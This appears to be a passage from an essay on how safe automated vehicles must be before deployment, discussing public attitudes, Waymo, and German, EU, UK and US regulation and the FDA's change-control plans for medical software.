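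The people most exposed to automated vehicles aren't necessarily the most hostile to them. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a finding by Hulse and colleagues that pedestrians and cyclists viewed the vehicles more favourably than drivers did. This finding is weak evidence of how pedestrians and cyclists would view a car with a relative risk of 2.

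### A bias or a reasonable concern

Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people compare self-driving cars with an idealised picture of their own driving, and that this double standard leads to more deaths by slowing adoption. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, describes a power cut in San Francisco that put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash, but some stopped to wait for remote staff. Videos of the stopped cars made the local news, while the deaths of the about 115 Americans killed in crashes on an average day did not.

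In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every American car becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But everyone who still dies is a child on a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would care more about those children than about the 30,000 lives saved, and would be right to.

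Koopman calls a pattern like this a *risk hot spot*. Less extreme examples include cars that drive into floodwater or block fire engines. To prevent them, Koopman would require a car to meet several minimum standards, including an average risk no worse than that of comparable human driving, no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group, and defensive driving as good as a competent professional's. Doing extremely well on one standard would not make up for failing another. A car that met them all would not have to be perfect before it was deployed.

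Slotkin is right that some of the public's demands are hard to justify. If two taxis are known to be equally safe, it is odd to demand that the driverless one be safer. But people seldom know that the two are equally safe. Liu, Wang and Vincent told students that a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average driver, and the students still trusted it less. That lower trust, rather than fear, explained why they found its risk less acceptable. Someone who doubts a company's figures has a good reason to ask for a margin of safety. A survey about average risk also can't show how much people care about who gets hurt.

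Neither reading gives any reason to think that people are mistaken to reject a car that is more dangerous than a human driver. Slotkin relies on Waymo's low crash rates, and correcting the double standard would only lower the requirement to the safety of a human driver. Koopman treats that level as the starting point.

Early deaths could also provoke what Shariff and colleagues describe as *betrayal aversion*, an especially strong reaction to harm from something that is supposed to protect people. In an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. A company that advertised its cars as lifesavers while they killed more people than human drivers would risk the same reaction, and perhaps the backlash that RAND warned about.

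### The death that Waymo expects

At a TechCrunch conference in 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot, and she thought it would. She said Waymo's staff talk about when such crashes will happen, not whether, and "we plan for them". Streetsblog, which campaigns for safer streets, understood the plan to include temporarily withdrawing cars for more tests.

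Streetsblog objected that Mawakana was accepting some deaths in order to prevent others. It argued that governments should aim for zero road deaths, and that they could get much closer with protected cycle lanes, automatic braking and devices that stop habitual speeders from speeding. It also quoted a journalist who considered Waymo far ahead of its competitors because it had expanded so slowly and deliberately.

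Mawakana was being realistic in expecting a fatal crash. Any company whose cars drive far enough will eventually be involved in one, even if its cars never make a mistake, because other drivers will run into them. The remark was not a defence of early deployment, because Mawakana did not say that Waymo would accept more deaths than human drivers would cause.

Her prediction about society is less certain. People may well accept a death in which a speeding driver hits a Waymo car from behind, but they are less likely to accept one that an ordinary driver would easily have prevented. Koopman expects statistics about lives saved to be a poor answer to such a death.

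### What "promises" allows

The second rule of Germany's ethics commission makes licensing a car depend on whether doing so "promises" less harm than human driving. The grammar gives some support to reading this as less harm in the long run, because the subject of "promises" is the licensing, not the car.

The commission's other statements make that reading unlikely. Its first rule, which *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) quotes alongside the second, gives the main purpose of automated driving as improving safety for all road users. A summary of the commission's findings from iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, calls automated driving an ethical imperative "if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers", which puts the condition in the present tense. Shariff and colleagues go further and interpret the commission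 as requiring cars that are demonstrably safer.

The word has a simpler explanation. Any licence for a new car has to depend on a forecast of how the car will perform, which a regulator can make from tests of the car itself. Nothing in the rule suggests that the commission was also thinking of forecasts that a later version would be much safer. But the rule sets no standard for the evidence, so a lenient regulator could accept a weak forecast.

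The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by independent experts, is harder to reconcile with early deployment. According to Koopman and Widen, its first recommendation is that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. The recommendation is about groups such as cyclists and pedestrians, not present and future generations. But a car that is more dangerous overall than human drivers must be more dangerous to at least one of these groups, and the recommendation makes no exception for later gains.

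The same recommendation would also exclude some cars that save lives, such as Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Under the fifth recommendation, cars should also adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. Neither the German nor the European report is legally binding.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has put a similar standard into law. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

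The second aim alone might leave room for early deployment, because it sets no date by which the roads must be safer. A developer could argue that extra deaths in 2028 would lead to much safer roads by 2040. The first aim mostly rules out this argument. It says that vehicles "will achieve" the required safety, but the test for authorisation is whether a vehicle *is* capable of travelling safely, so a car that needs two more years on the road to become capable doesn't pass. The Act defines travelling safely as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard".

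The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, sets the safety of a careful and competent driver as the minimum. If such drivers crash about a third less often than average, as Goodall estimated for careful Americans, a car only 10% safer than average would not meet that minimum.

The government considered and rejected a higher standard, partly because it would delay cars that might save lives. British policy therefore treats delay only as a reason not to raise the standard further. Another draft principle is that developers should avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to a group of road users. This is looser than the European recommendation because it seems to allow a proportionate increase.

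The draft contains no numerical target. The UK Government explains that small trials can't provide enough data to test one, that local crash records are unreliable, and that crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. Assessors would instead judge how the car drives, including whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. The government believes that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but a car could behave well in every test and still have a rare fault that made it more dangerous than a human driver. The government would have to rely on its yearly review of the whole fleet to detect such a fault.

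The public also tends to think in terms of behaviour. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, half of them for people who don't drive. Participants generally accepted the standard once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They most trusted independent certification and real-world safety data. They distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers, so a company's assurance that its cars will improve is unlikely to persuade them.

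The transport secretary can't yet authorise any vehicle under the Act, because both Houses of Parliament must first approve the principles. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the government plans the secondary legislation for the second half of 2027. A draft United Nations regulation also uses a careful and competent driver as its standard, and in June the government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

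### American recalls and Californian permits

American federal law comes closest to permitting early deployment, mainly because it requires little beforehand. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. When Goodall reviewed the rules in 2021, no federal or state regulation set a maximum crash rate for automated vehicles. In a state that allowed it, a developer could deploy a car that drove worse than a human without having to argue that it would improve.

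Federal regulators intervene mostly after something goes wrong. NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and the company has to fix the cars even if it expects its next version to be much safer. Koopman says recalls work well for a specific fault but hardly ever deal with a car that crashes more than others. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Its roads might be much more dangerous than they are now, but there might be no specific fault to justify a recall. Human 18-year-olds soon become better drivers, but the recall system would put little pressure on the developer to improve its cars.

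Congress has been stricter about exemptions. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption from a safety standard to try out a new safety feature on the road, but the feature must already be at least as safe as the standard it replaces, even if the trial is expected to make it safer.

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment. Its vehicle code requires the Department of Motor Vehicles to approve deployment if the company's testing and other information satisfy the department that the cars are safe to operate on public roads. The department judges the cars as they are, though the code doesn't define "safe" as a crash rate or a comparison with human drivers. It can also suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless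 cars breaks a traffic law.

### Approving improvements to medical software in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device and its planned improvements together. Suppose a company makes a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The company would normally need new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect the program's safety or effectiveness, which makes frequent retraining slow and expensive. Since December 2022, the law has let the company instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release any update that stays within the plan and passes the tests.

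The FDA may approve a plan for future changes only if the device is safe and effective without them, so expected improvement can't make up for a device that isn't yet safe enough. If the program misses too many strokes today, the FDA can't approve its plan, even if the maker expects the next version to miss half as many. The FDA sometimes accepts more uncertainty about a device for a life-threatening condition with no good treatment. Even then, it weighs the probable benefits and risks of using that device, not the benefits of a later one that the maker hopes to develop from the results.

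A similar system for self-driving cars would admit a car that already met the standard and set in advance how the developer would test each kind of update. It could make later improvement faster and safer, but it would do little for a developer whose car was still more dangerous than human drivers. It also would not catch every bad update. Unless someone had thought to include school buses in the tests, a plan would not have stopped the Waymo release that led its cars to pass them.
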